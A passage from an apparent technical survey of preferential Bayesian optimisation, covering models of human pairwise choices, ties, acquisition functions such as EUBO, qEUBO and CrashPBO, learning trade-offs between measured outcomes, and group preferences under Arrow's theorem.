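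The disagreement over computing time is probably due to differences in the programs and settings compared. An engineer whose simulations take an hour each can easily spare a minute of sampling for better estimates. The same delay would be more of a nuisance in a photo editor, where the user waits for the next slider. The Laplace approximation remains common, and Menn and colleagues still present it as the way to fit their model for tuning robots.

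### Weighted sums need fewer answers

The weighted cost for the brackets is also a utility model, with a fixed form and one unknown number, so it fits into the same scheme. In the first section, choosing C over A ruled out every weight on mass above about 0.71. Now suppose the user makes errors, and picks the lower-cost bracket 84% of the time when the costs differ by 0.1. If all weights were equally likely beforehand, choosing C reduces the probability of a weight above 0.71 from 29% to 8%, and further answers can correct a mistake.

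A weighted sum applies the same single weight to every possible bracket, so each answer improves its predictions for all of them, including those very different from any the user has seen. With a Gaussian process, each answer mostly improves predictions for designs similar to those the user has seen. The weighted sum therefore needs fewer answers, provided the user judges by a weighted sum.

If the user's preferences don't fit the form the model assumes, more answers won't help. For example, a user might prefer the version of C that bends by 1.7 mm to both A and B. No weight fits both answers, so the model has to treat at least one as an error, however often the user repeats it. A Gaussian process can fit both. A later section covers the harm caused by optimising a utility of the wrong form.

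This problem arose in *How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025), the robot study mentioned earlier. A robot pushed a block to a target, and an expert chose between pairs of pushes. The expert had written a cost function with weights of 0.1 on time, 1 on distance from the target and 1 on abrupt sideways motion. After seeing real pushes, the researchers changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11 so that the expert's favourites had the lowest costs. The expert's choices still contradicted the cost function in several cases, though rarely among the pushes with the lowest costs.

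De Witte and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian process to the same choices and report that it agreed with the expert better. It heavily penalised one slow push that needed a large correction at the end, a fault that the expert's formula didn't account for. Some of the better agreement is expected, because a flexible model can closely fit the choices it learned from. The expert's opinion of new pushes on the real robot also matched the model's predictions, which is more convincing, although this was an informal judgement.

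The two kinds of model overlap, since a Gaussian process with a *linear kernel* is a weighted sum with uncertain weights. Chu and Ghahramani used one to rank documents described by 576 word frequencies, with at most 1,000 comparisons to learn from.

### Ties

Neither the probit nor the logistic formula leaves room for "no difference", since the chances of the two answers add up to 1. For PrefOpt, Dewancker and colleagues use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number β, which is at least 1:

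P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + β e^−(f(A) − f(B))).

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that the user prefers B, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. In effect, the user names a winner only if its perceived lead is more than ln β. With β = 1 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic one. With β = 2, the chances are as follows.

| f(A) − f(B) | A preferred | No difference | B preferred |
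|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

If the system had no reason to favour either design, a tie leaves the expected difference at 0 but makes large differences less likely. β should be higher for a user who can detect only large differences. PrefOpt infers the utilities and the kernel widths from the answers but not β, so someone has to choose it.

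To reduce computation, PrefOpt also gives each utility a separate bell curve. This loses the link that a comparison creates between two utilities. The answer "A is better than B" gives more information about the gap between the two than about their overall level, so if A turns out to be worse than expected, B probably is too.

Dewancker and colleagues tested the program with simulated users who declared a tie whenever two scores on a test function differed by less than a fixed amount. The search beat random search at tolerances of both 0.001 and 0.1. A real user's threshold may vary between designs, and they could find it easier to tell two thin brackets apart than two thick ones. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, include such limits of discernment in the same framework as the other choice models.

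### What comparisons cannot reveal

The choice formulas depend only on differences between utilities. Adding 100 to the utility of every design doesn't change any predictions, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. The system can learn that C is the best bracket so far without learning whether C is good. A user who dislikes all three brackets can give the same answers as one who would gladly build any of them.

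Setting the zero of the utility function requires another kind of answer. Benavoli and colleagues describe a machine that produces nothing at some settings. They label each setting as valid or not and model the probability that it is valid as Φ(f), so a utility f of 0 means an even chance. This assumes that settings that make better products are also more likely to work. An engineer could use the same formula for whether they would accept a design, where the assumption is more natural.

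Comparisons can't separate the scale of the utilities from the noise either. Utilities of 3 and 2 with √2 σ = 1 give the better design an 84% chance of being chosen, and so do utilities of 30 and 20 with √2 σ = 10. The answers therefore can't distinguish a user with strong preferences and noisy judgement from one with mild preferences and precise judgement. Benavoli and colleagues set σ² to 0.5 for this reason, and let the variance of the prior account for the scale.

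The noise in the user's answers also shows how far apart designs are. If the user picks C over A 70% of the time and C over B 95% of the time, B must be further behind C than A is. If they pick C every time in both cases, the answers give only an order, and any utilities in that order fit equally well. The estimated gaps then depend largely on the prior and the assumed noise. It is therefore risky to read a learned utility of 2 as "twice as good" as 1, or to compare the numbers learned from two colleagues.

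### Checking the fit on answers held back

A flexible model can reproduce the answers it learned from and still predict new ones badly. The test is to set some answers aside, fit the model to the rest, and compare how many of the held-back answers it predicts correctly with the half that guessing would get right.

Chu and Ghahramani tested their Gaussian process on five public data sets, with 20,000 held-back pairs for each. It got between 12% and 18% of the pairs wrong after learning from 100 to 1,000 comparisons, and made significantly fewer errors than a competing method on three of the five data sets. The answers came from recorded values such as house prices, so they contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

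An engineering session has far fewer answers to hold back for testing. If a model gets 16 of 20 held-back answers right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 58% to 92%. With so few answers, it is better to leave out one at a time, refit the model, predict the missing answer, and repeat this for every answer. Comparisons from a single ranking should be left out together, because some of them follow from the others.

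The acquisition function relies on the model's predicted probabilities, which counting correct predictions doesn't test. A common score for these probabilities is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice, and lower is better. Always giving 50% scores 0.69. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its predictions 80% probability scores 0.50 on average. With the same accuracy but 99% probability, it scores 0.93, which is worse than always giving 50%.

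No model can predict every answer if the user is inconsistent. Asking some questions twice shows how inconsistent they are. If the user picks the better design 85% of the time, their repeated answers will agree only about 75% of the time, but a perfect model would still predict 85% of the answers. A model's accuracy can therefore be higher than the rate at which the user's repeated answers agree.

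The held-back pairs also need to resemble the choices that matter. Once the search is under way, most questions involve designs that already look promising, so predicting the user's choices between them correctly is weak evidence that the utility function is accurate over the rest of the range. A few randomly chosen pairs would test it more widely, though these questions may not help the search.

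## Choosing which designs to show next

The predictions of a utility model fitted to a few dozen answers are much more certain for some designs than for others. Before each question, the system must choose between showing designs whose predicted utility is already high and designs whose utility is still uncertain.

### Breeding designs without a model

In *interactive evolutionary computation*, a genetic algorithm shows the user a group of designs, then makes the next group by mixing and randomly altering the design variables of the ones the user keeps. For example, it might combine a bracket that has a 4 mm plate and a 10 mm rib with one that has a 6 mm plate and a 20 mm rib to make one with a 4 mm plate and a 21 mm rib. In Richard Dawkins's *Biomorphs* program of 1986, people bred insect-like line drawings by choosing one parent per generation.

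The method needs no utility model. However, it keeps no record of what the user rejected, so a poor design can return a few generations later. The user also has to look at a lot of designs: ten generations of 16 designs each add up to 160.

The 2007 system by Brochu and colleagues kept all the user's choices. It fitted a Gaussian process model of the user's utility to them and used the model to fill the next gallery, so a rejection in the first round could still affect which options appeared in the tenth.

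### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Javier González and colleagues named preferential Bayesian optimisation in 2017. It usually follows the same cycle as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but the acquisition function scores pairs of designs, and the user's choice between the two replaces a measured score. At the end, the program returns the design with the highest estimated utility.

González and colleagues directly modelled the chance that one design beats another, for every possible pair, and searched for the design with the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen design. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *qEUBO* that this average is taken over the entire range of designs, which makes it impractical to compute with even a moderate number of design variables. Most later methods score pairs with the kind of utility model described in the previous section.

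### Picking a challenger for the best design

Many acquisition functions keep one design fixed, usually the user's favourite so far, and score possible challengers. Suppose the favourite, A, has an estimated utility of 1.0, and there are three challengers. B is a slight variation on A, C is less familiar, and D is unlike anything the user has seen.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
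| Standard deviation of its difference from A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Expected improvement on A | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Upper confidence bound (β = 2) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Chance that a random draw puts it above A | 16% | 37% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about its chance of winning | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

*Expected improvement* normally compares each new design with the best measured score. A user's choices provide no scores, so developers have to choose a stand-in, which is design A in this example. Astudillo and colleagues describe a 2010 animation tool that used the highest estimate among the designs already shown, and a 2014 system for fitting hearing aids that used the design the user chose in the last question.

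An *upper confidence bound* scores each design by adding β times the standard deviation to the estimated difference, where β is a number someone has to choose. With β = 2, the rule picks D, which is probably far worse than A but has a slight chance of being excellent. With β = 1, the scores of C and D fall to 1.0 and 0, and the rule picks C.

*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible utility function at random from the model and picks that function's best design. A duelling version can make a separate draw for each design in the pair. C is above A in 37% of draws, so the method picks C fairly often without anyone setting a β. The 2017 version uses a random draw to choose only one of the designs, then pairs it with the design whose result against it is most uncertain.

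The *most uncertain challenger* is the design whose chance of winning is hardest to estimate, which may not be the design whose chance is closest to 50%. If the user's noise is √2 σ = 1, as in the previous section, the model gives B a 42% chance of beating A and C a 39% chance. B's chance is closer to 50% only because B is so similar to A that the user can hardly tell them apart. The 42% estimate is already fairly certain, whereas C's true chance could be almost anything. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of each chance. C has the largest, and D is a close second even though it is estimated to be a poor design, because this rule does not account for how good a challenger is likely to be.

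### The expected utility of the best option

EUBO, short for *expected utility of the best option*, scores the pair as a whole:

EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E[max(f(x₁), f(x₂))].

Zhiyuan Jerry Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for questions about measured outcomes, which the next section covers. If the two designs have estimates m₁ and m₂, and their difference has standard deviation s, the score is

m₁ Φ(δ/s) + m₂ Φ(−δ/s) + s φ(δ/s), where δ = m₁ − m₂

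and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For A and B this is 0.84 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 1.02. For A and C it is 0.63 + 0.18 + 0.57 = 1.38, and for A and D it is 1.25. The system therefore asks about A and C. B has a higher estimate than C, but it can hardly be much better than A, so the user's answer would gain little.

When A is fixed, EUBO equals A's estimate plus the expected improvement on A, so the two rules rank the challengers identically. EUBO can also choose both designs. If the estimates are independent, and A and B are equally uncertain, B against C scores 1.26, so A against C is still the better pair to show.

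Astudillo and colleagues extended the rule to any number q of designs on the screen and called it qEUBO. Their main argument for it concerns the last question of a session. After the user compares two designs, the system recommends the design with the highest estimated utility, which may not be one of the two shown. Because the user can give only two answers, the system can end up recommending at most two designs. If it showed those two instead, a user who makes no errors would pick the better one, and the result would be at least as good on average. The best final question is therefore a pair whose better design has the highest expected utility, which is the pair EUBO selects.

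The argument covers only one question ahead and assumes perfect answers. For users who make errors according to the logistic model, Astudillo and colleagues prove that the expected utility of the recommendation is at most 0.28λ below the best achievable with perfect answers when each question shows two designs, and at most 0.60λ below it when each shows four, where λ is the size of the noise. At λ = 1, the noise level in the previous section's logistic formula, the limit for pairs is 0.28. That is almost three-quarters of the 0.38 that the question about A and C could add, so the guarantee is weak for a noisy user.

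### Why ordinary expected improvement can stall

Some systems choose pairs using qEI, a version of expected improvement that ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses to pick several trials at once. It scores a pair of designs by how much the better one is expected to exceed the best estimate so far. Early in a session, qEI selects nearly the same pairs as qEUBO, but their choices can differ later.

Suppose the user has compared A with so many designs that its utility is known to be very close to 1.0. A new design, E, has the same estimate and uncertainty as C. For A against C, qEI is 0.38, because only C could improve on A's known utility. For C against E it is 0.68, because either design could. But the user's choice between C and E wouldn't show whether either is better than A. The qEUBO scores are 1.38 for A against C and 1.35 for C against E, so qEUBO selects the comparison with A.

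Astudillo and colleagues prove that on some problems qEI never closes the gap to the best design, however many questions the user answers. They also prove that qEUBO's expected gap shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions, if the set of designs is finite, each question compares two designs, and some technical conditions hold. They then simulated a common engineering situation, in which a reasonably good design is already in use and well understood. On a test function with seven design variables, qEI stalled while qEUBO kept improving.

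The main benchmark has six problems with four to seven design variables. Three are standard test functions. The others are a car cab design problem, a problem built from people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation problem. For the animation, people compared particle effects 100 times, choosing which looked more like fire, and a model fitted to their answers then stood in for the user. In every problem, the answers during the search came from a formula with added noise. Each run began with four random questions per design variable and continued with 150 chosen ones, for a total of 178 with seven variables. With pairwise questions, qEUBO did best on every problem except the car cab.

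Showing four designs instead of two let the search reach the same quality in fewer questions. Showing six instead of four helped less, and less consistently. However, a question with four designs can take twice as many simulations as one with two, and the benchmark counts only questions.

qEUBO took between 7 and 12 seconds on average to choose each question. Astudillo and colleagues suggest hiding this delay by calculating the next question for every possible answer while the user is still thinking. The larger obstacle for engineers is the number of answers, since few would sit through 178 comparisons. The benchmark results also say nothing about how the rules rank when a person gets tired or changes their mind. A later section describes a comparison of acquisition functions on a robot.

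### The exact knowledge gradient

The *knowledge gradient* of a question is the expected increase in the highest estimated utility once the user answers it. For a pair of designs, the program finds the highest estimate across all designs if the user prefers the first, and again if the user prefers the second. It averages the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the current highest estimate. EUBO finds the pair that maximises this quantity for a user who makes no errors. People had thought the calculation intractable for a user who does make errors, because the updated distribution is no longer Gaussian.

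*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* shows that the part needed for this calculation has an exact formula. If the user prefers x₁ to x₂, and √2 σ = 1, the estimate for any design x changes by

(φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) × Cov[f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)] / √(Var[f(x₁) − f(x₂)] + 1),

where τ is the estimated difference between x₁ and x₂ divided by the same square root. This is the calculation that gave 0.46 for the winner of a single comparison in the previous section. A design's estimate rises if its utility tends to go up and down with the winner's lead.

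In the example with A, B and C, this user's noise reduces the value of comparing A with C from 0.38 to 0.28. Comparing A with B becomes worthless, because the estimate for A would still be higher if the user picked B, so the system would recommend A either way.

Kaiwen Wu and Jacob Gardner, who derived the formula, tested it on six functions with two to seven design variables. Each run had 100 questions after the initial ones. The answers were simulated, with the noise set so that comparisons within the best 1% of the range were wrong either 10% or 30% of the time. At the lower noise level, the exact method beat EUBO, expected improvement and random search on all but one function. At the higher level it still beat nearly all of them. Expected improvement was also competitive, although it had stalled in the tests by Astudillo and colleagues. This may be because Wu and Gardner's runs did not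 include a design that was already well known at the start.

They also report a case where the exact method does worse than EUBO. On a function called Levy, with two design variables and error-free answers, EUBO ended 0.0182 below the best possible value after 50 questions, and the exact method ended 0.0191 below. The difference is tiny, but its cause could matter elsewhere. The exact method used a model with noisy answers, although there was no noise. Under that model, the answer to a close comparison is unreliable, so the method kept the two designs in each question well apart. EUBO mostly made close comparisons around the best region, which worked well because the answers were error-free. An engineer who uses the exact method has to estimate how noisy the user's judgement is.

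The formula is exact only for the next answer, and the model of previous answers is still a Gaussian approximation. The formula also applies only to pairs, so galleries need qEUBO or something similar.

### Many design variables

The tests so far had at most seven design variables. With dozens, the range of designs is so large that an acquisition function can keep finding unexplored regions for the whole session. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to the neighbourhood of a good design, using three methods adapted from ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

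TuRPBO keeps a box around the best design and picks new candidates only from inside it. If the user prefers a candidate to the current best, the step counts as a success. After several successes in a row the box grows, and after several failures it shrinks. GIPBO estimates the slope of the utility at the current design by testing as many nearby designs as there are design variables, then takes a fixed step uphill. PrefSQP also estimates the curvature, which indicates how far away the peak might be.

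Menn and colleagues compared these local methods with global methods, including qEUBO, on randomly generated functions with 8 to 96 variables and on standard test functions. They simulated each choice between designs by comparing noisy function values. The local methods did best when there were many variables and the utility changed sharply. On smooth functions they sometimes did worse than global search, because they started from only two designs and could get stuck on a low peak. TuRPBO was the most reliable, because its box is initially wide enough to escape a poor starting point.

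Menn and colleagues also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 variables. Each search started from the best of a set of random trials, five per variable, and then ran for ten more trials per variable, or 1,020 for the larger robot. TuRPBO reached the best final result on both robots, and the local methods generally wasted fewer trials on bad settings. Without the initial random trials, purely local search became less reliable.

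The experiments show that local search scales better than global search when answers take no human effort. But no engineer is going to judge 1,020 robot runs, and local search hasn't yet been shown to work with the few dozen answers a person would give. Menn and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. For now, the most usable lesson is probably to start from an existing design that works reasonably well and search around it.

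Computing time also varies a lot between the methods. On a 32-variable function, a run took about 9 minutes with TuRPBO and more than 4 hours with GIPBO. A simplified GIPBO that picks the nearby designs at random took 12 seconds.

### Trials that crash

When the design is a controller for a real machine, some settings make the machine fall over or hit its stops. A standard comparison records only that the crashed trial lost. Menn and colleagues let the user report the crash as well. The program then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed design loses to every design that didn't crash, including those the user tests later. The utility estimate falls sharply around the crashed settings, so the acquisition function tends to avoid them. A "crash" can be anything the user finds unacceptable, so the user doesn't have to define a constraint.

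The tests of CrashPBO used functions with one to eight variables, where about half of the range counted as a crash. Formulas gave the answers, EUBO chose the trials, and each run lasted ten trials per variable. The table shows the share of trials that crashed.

| What the user compares | Without crash reports | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| A new design and the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| A new design and the previous one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
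| Two new designs | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The main result, 63% fewer crashes, comes from the first row. When each question showed two new designs, the usual way to run EUBO, crash reports reduced crashes by only a third. Comparing with the best design so far still led to the best final designs, and crash reports improved those slightly too.

People judged the trials on three real robots. Three lab members each tuned the timing of a small drone's backflip in 15 trials, and ended up with a small flip, a round one and a fast one. Each member had two or three crashes, and trials with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for those without. On a motorised pendulum that has to swing itself upright, one user ran 20 trials with each method. Four swing-ups failed with CrashPBO, eight with plain EUBO and nine with random settings. With a weight added to the pendulum, the failures were six,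 eight and twelve. Each method had only one session per condition, so the gap between CrashPBO and EUBO could easily be due to chance.

The number of artificial comparisons also grows quickly. With 16 successful trials and 4 crashes, there are 64 of them, all based on four crash reports. The model treats them as independent, so a single unlucky crash counts as 16 lost comparisons. A setting can crash by chance, as on the pendulum, where one of the starting settings failed in the CrashPBO session but worked in the EUBO session. Repeating a trial that crashed unexpectedly before reporting the crash would guard against this, where a repeat is safe.

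### Designs that are expensive to make or don't keep

EUBO is usually run with two new designs per question, which is wasteful if each one has to be printed, machined or simulated overnight. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo et al., 2025) accounts separately for the resources needed to produce a design and those needed to judge it. If a bracket takes an hour to print and each comparison takes five minutes, a 40-hour week allows the following:

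| What the user compares | Brackets printed | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two new brackets | 38 | 19 |
| One new bracket and the previous one | 37 | 36 |
| One new bracket and up to five earlier ones | 29 | 130 |

Erarslan and colleagues ran EUBO in these three ways on three test functions, with simulated answers. When only judging took much effort, showing two new designs per question worked best, though comparing one new design with the previous one was not much worse. When production and judging took about the same effort, comparing each new design with the previous one was best. When production took most of the effort, it helped to compare each new design with several old ones. In the bracket example, that means 130 comparisons in a week, so the user may run out of patience before the printer reaches its capacity.

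Some designs can't be kept for later comparison. Erarslan and colleagues worked with a food extruder that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Operators have to judge the samples while they are warm, so they can compare each new sample only with the previous one. For this situation, the researchers developed CPBO, which picks the new design whose comparison with the previous one should reveal most about the highest achievable utility.

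CPBO also accepts "no difference" as an answer. As in PrefOpt, the perceived gap between two designs has to exceed a threshold before the user names a winner, but CPBO estimates this threshold from the user's answers. It tends to select designs whose expected gap from the previous one is close to the threshold, because the answer would almost certainly be "no difference" if the gap were far below it, and the winner would be obvious if the gap were far above.

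In simulations with 30 comparisons per run, CPBO ended closer to the best design on average than EUBO on all seven test functions. The simulated user could not choose between the two designs in 10% to 34% of random pairs. EUBO was better when the simulated user always named a winner, and CPBO overtook it once about one comparison in ten ended in "no difference". These simulations favoured CPBO somewhat, because the simulated users followed exactly the model of ties that it assumes. A fairer test kept that model and changed only the acquisition function. On three functions, CPBO's acquisition function still beat two kinds of upper confidence bound.

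Three operators then used CPBO to set the extruder's temperature, water feed and screw speed. Each made 30 comparisons, the first 15 on a fixed plan, and answered "no difference" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final product. Each then tried one to four times to beat it by hand, and none succeeded. The trial did not compare CPBO with an operator working alone for the same time. Producing a sample took roughly 5 to 10 minutes and judging it took about as long again, so 30 rounds would take 5 to 10 hours. Manual tuning can take a full working day, so the trial shows that the method works in a real plant but not that it saves time.

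### Learning from earlier users

A new session normally starts with no data on the user's preferences, so the first designs it shows are little better than random. Other people may already have tuned something similar. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* describes Meta-PO, which stores a utility model for each earlier user. It weights these models and combines their acquisition scores with those of the new user's own model. For every pair of designs the new user has compared, a stored model gains weight if it predicts the same winner as the new user's model. The stored models have the most influence at the start, and this influence fades as the new user gives more answers.

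In the main test, 36 people adjusted 12 colour settings of photos to match themes such as "warm" or "golden hour", using the zoomable grid from Sequential Gallery. The first 12 people worked without help from earlier users' models. The program then used their models to help the other 24, half of whom worked on the same themes and half on new ones. Everyone completed 15 rounds per photo and marked when they were satisfied.

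| Group | Satisfied within 15 rounds | Average rounds until satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier users | 77% of photos | 9.5 |
| Earlier users, same themes | 97% | 5.9 |
| Earlier users, new themes | 96% | 7.4 |

The averages leave out the photos that never satisfied the user. Most of these were in the first group, so the true saving is probably larger. If each failure counted as 15 rounds, the averages for the first two groups would be about 10.8 and 6.1. A smaller study of lighting in a virtual room, with seven settings and ten people, found a similar drop, from 6.9 rounds to 4.1, for the same themes.

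These are the strongest results with people among the variants described here, but the task suited the method because most people have a broadly similar idea of a "warm" photo. Engineers who tune the same kind of machine might agree as much. A firm that keeps records of past sessions could easily check this by testing how well a model fitted to one engineer's choices predicts another's.

Collecting data from earlier sessions takes time, and any change to the task may mean starting again. Earlier methods needed data from at least ten people, according to Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026), who used simulated users instead in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*. For a keyboard that floats in virtual reality, they started from established models of human movement, such as Fitts's law, which uses a target's distance and size to predict how long it takes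 to reach. They varied the numbers in these models to create a wide range of simulated typists, then trained a neural network on them to act as the acquisition function. If a real user behaves unlike any of the simulated ones, the system relies more on a standard acquisition function.

Liao and colleagues report that, in a study with real users, the system needed significantly fewer rounds to personalise the keyboard than standard Bayesian optimisation. However, it learned from measured typing performance rather than from comparisons between designs. Human movement can be simulated with well-tested models, such as Fitts's law, whose parameters have published ranges. There is no similar model of an engineer's taste in brackets, so anyone simulating those users would have to guess what real engineers want.

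## Learning trade-offs between measured outcomes

The methods in the previous section learn directly how much the user likes each design. Engineers often have more to go on. A simulation reports a bracket's mass and deflection, so only the relative value of the two is unknown. The quantity to maximise is then

g(f(x)),

where x is the design, f(x) is the list of its outcomes, and g is the user's utility for such a list. For bracket A, f(x) is 1.0 kg and 2.0 mm. If the user judges by the weighted cost, g is that cost with its sign reversed.

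### Two models instead of one

The program fits one model to f and another to g. Each trial measures f by returning a number for every outcome, so the ordinary Gaussian process formulas apply. The program learns g from comparisons, as before, but the user now compares lists of outcomes.

The program can ask the user to compare hypothetical outcomes. For example, it can ask whether the user would prefer 1.1 kg and 1.7 mm or 1.3 kg and 1.3 mm before anyone has designed either bracket. If a simulation takes an hour, simulating two new designs for each of 25 questions takes 50 hours. Hypothetical questions need no simulation, so the user can answer all 25 in one sitting.

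The second model, g, is often easier to learn as well. For a bracket with 20 design variables and two measured outcomes, g has only two inputs. The shape of g is also usually simple, since most people want less mass and less deflection, whereas moving a rib may have complicated effects. If the user's preferences change or a colleague takes over, the earlier trials remain useful because only g has to be learned again. Learning g has less of an advantage when the outcomes outnumber the design variables, as in one of the benchmarks below.

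All of this assumes that the user cares only about the measured outcomes. Two brackets with the same mass and deflection get the same utility even if one is ugly, a problem a later section covers. The user must also be able to interpret the numbers. An engineer who can judge a drawing at a glance may have no sense of how much the difference between 1.3 and 1.7 mm of deflection matters.

### Narrowing the weights

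Interactive methods for several outcomes are much older than preferential Bayesian optimisation. Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius published a well-known one in 1976. Their method applies to linear programs, in which every outcome and constraint is a weighted sum of the design variables. In its basic form, it also assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes. The method starts with some set of weights and finds the best design for them. The user then compares feasible designs or says which changes would be welcome. The method discards all weights that contradict the answers, picks new ones from those that remain, and repeats.

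Suppose the user says that bracket A is better than B. Under the weighted cost, this means

w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 2.0 < w × 1.4 + (1 − w) × 1.2,

so w must be greater than 2/3. B has the lowest cost only for weights below 0.6, so the answer rules it out, even though the user has never compared it with C. C is best for weights from 2/3 to about 0.71 and A for anything higher, so the next question should be about those two.

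With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the part of it on one side of a straight line. Each additional outcome adds a dimension, and usually more questions are needed.

One wrong answer can make the method permanently discard the user's true weights. If people get one comparison in ten wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 35%. The Bayesian treatment of weights described earlier avoids this problem.

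### Aiming at a reference point

In a reference-point method, the user names a desired level for each outcome. The program finds the design that comes closest, and the user looks at the result and adjusts the levels. A common measure of closeness is the largest shortfall on any outcome, with each shortfall divided by that outcome's range.

No weight below 1 would select the version of C that bends by 1.7 mm. The user asks for a mass of 1.1 kg and a deflection of 1.5 mm. The shortfalls, scaled by the ranges of mass (0.4 kg) and deflection (0.8 mm), are as follows. A negative number means the bracket does better than the user asked.

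| Bracket | Mass | Deflection | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.75 | −0.38 | 0.75 |
| C, bending 1.7 mm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The program picks C. Reference points can therefore reach Pareto-optimal designs that a weighted sum misses. However, the user does most of the searching, and the basic method carries no learning from one round to the next. The user also has to set the first target without knowing what is possible.

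*Interactive decision maps* deal with that last difficulty by showing the achievable outcomes first. The program calculates their boundary and draws it like a topographical map. Two outcomes form the axes, coloured contours show a third, and sliders control the rest. The user clicks on a point, and the program finds the design that produces it. This works for up to about eight outcomes, but only if it is practical to run enough simulations to draw the boundary before the user sees anything.

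### Bayesian optimisation with preference exploration

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, developed a method for problems where trials are slow and users' answers are noisy. The program first tests a batch of designs spread over the range and fits a Gaussian process to their outcomes. It then alternates between question rounds and experiment rounds. In a question round, the user compares pairs of outcome lists, and the program updates its model of g after each answer. In an experiment round, the program uses both models to choose another batch of designs and tests them. At the end, the user sees the outcomes of every tested design and picks a favourite.

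The program needs to ask about combinations of outcomes that some design could produce. If it chose any value between the lowest and highest for each outcome, it could ask about a bracket that weighs 1.0 kg and bends by 1.2 mm. Any user would want that bracket, but it can't be built, so learning how the user ranks it against other impossible brackets doesn't help the search.

Lin and colleagues instead draw one random version of f from the outcome model. It agrees with the tests so far, apart from measurement noise, and fills the gaps between them in one plausible way. The program calculates the outcomes of every design under this version, then asks the user about the two designs whose outcomes have the highest EUBO score, the measure from the previous section. Each question uses a new draw. As test results accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the questions concentrate on outcomes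 that real designs can achieve. A second variant shifts the estimates for all designs using one shared set of random numbers, to approximate the best question to ask before one more experiment.

The program chooses the experiments using a version of expected improvement that averages over both kinds of uncertainty. It combines 32 draws of f with 8 draws of g and looks for a batch whose best design would improve most on the best design so far, on average over these 256 combinations. A design can score well because either its outcomes or the user's opinion of them is uncertain.

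Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight problems with five to eight design variables and three to nine outcomes. The problems included vehicle crash safety and the design of a car cab, which has seven variables and nine outcomes. Formulas simulated the users' preferences. Some were weighted sums, some had thresholds beyond which an improvement counted for less, and one gave higher scores to outcomes close to a target. The simulated users picked the worse option 10% of the time.

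That error rate came from five pilot studies at Meta with data scientists and engineers who tune recommendation systems. Participants compared lists of four to nine outcomes and took 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison on average. At that speed, 75 comparisons take about 15 minutes. The paper reports their speed and error rate, but not whether they ended up with better settings.

The main test had three question rounds of 25 comparisons, each followed by an experiment round. A run on the car cab problem used 75 answers and 80 tested designs. Both variants consistently reached a higher utility than the other methods, and only a search that knew the true utility from the start did better. The methods they beat included preferential Bayesian optimisation, which could ask only about designs it had already tested, and a search for the whole Pareto-optimal set. Choosing questions from the full range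 of each outcome also tended to do worse.

Lin and colleagues found little benefit in questioning the user over repeated sessions. When they asked all 75 questions in a single session after the first batch of tests, the final designs were not significantly worse. But preferential Bayesian optimisation gained a lot from repeated sessions. Its questions cover only tested designs, so in an early session the user can't be asked about anything better than the first batch.

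An engineer could therefore answer questions for a quarter of an hour and then leave the simulations to run for a week. However, the test used simulated users with fixed preferences. Real users may change their minds when they see what is possible, which is a reason to ask them again. With 30 runs per problem, the test could also have missed a small difference.

### Compared with the whole Pareto-optimal set

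Letting the user choose from the whole set after the search takes more computation with each added outcome. If ten designs are enough to show the trade-off between two outcomes, covering the set at the same spacing takes about 100 designs for three outcomes and 100 million for nine. A model of g lets the program concentrate its trials on the part of the set where the user is likely to choose.

A Pareto search also requires knowing whether more or less of each outcome is better. Lin and colleagues mention materials that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, and drugs whose concentration in the blood should stay near a target. An engineer who knows the target can use the distance from it as the outcome. If the target is a matter of judgement, learning g from the user's answers can locate the peak.

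Showing the whole set also has advantages. The user may notice that 20 g of extra mass halves the deflection, which a series of pairwise questions might never reveal. The set doesn't depend on a utility model that could be wrong, and several people with different priorities can use it. It is probably the better choice when there are two or three outcomes and simulations are quick, but finding the whole set is infeasible with nine outcomes and overnight tests.

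### Several people and Arrow's theorem

Members of a design team can share one model of f, but each has their own g, and they still have to agree on one design. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, show how majority voting can fail with three people and three options. Suppose the first engineer ranks the brackets A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each bracket loses to another by majority vote.

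In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can always meet these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of individual rankings;
- if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group;
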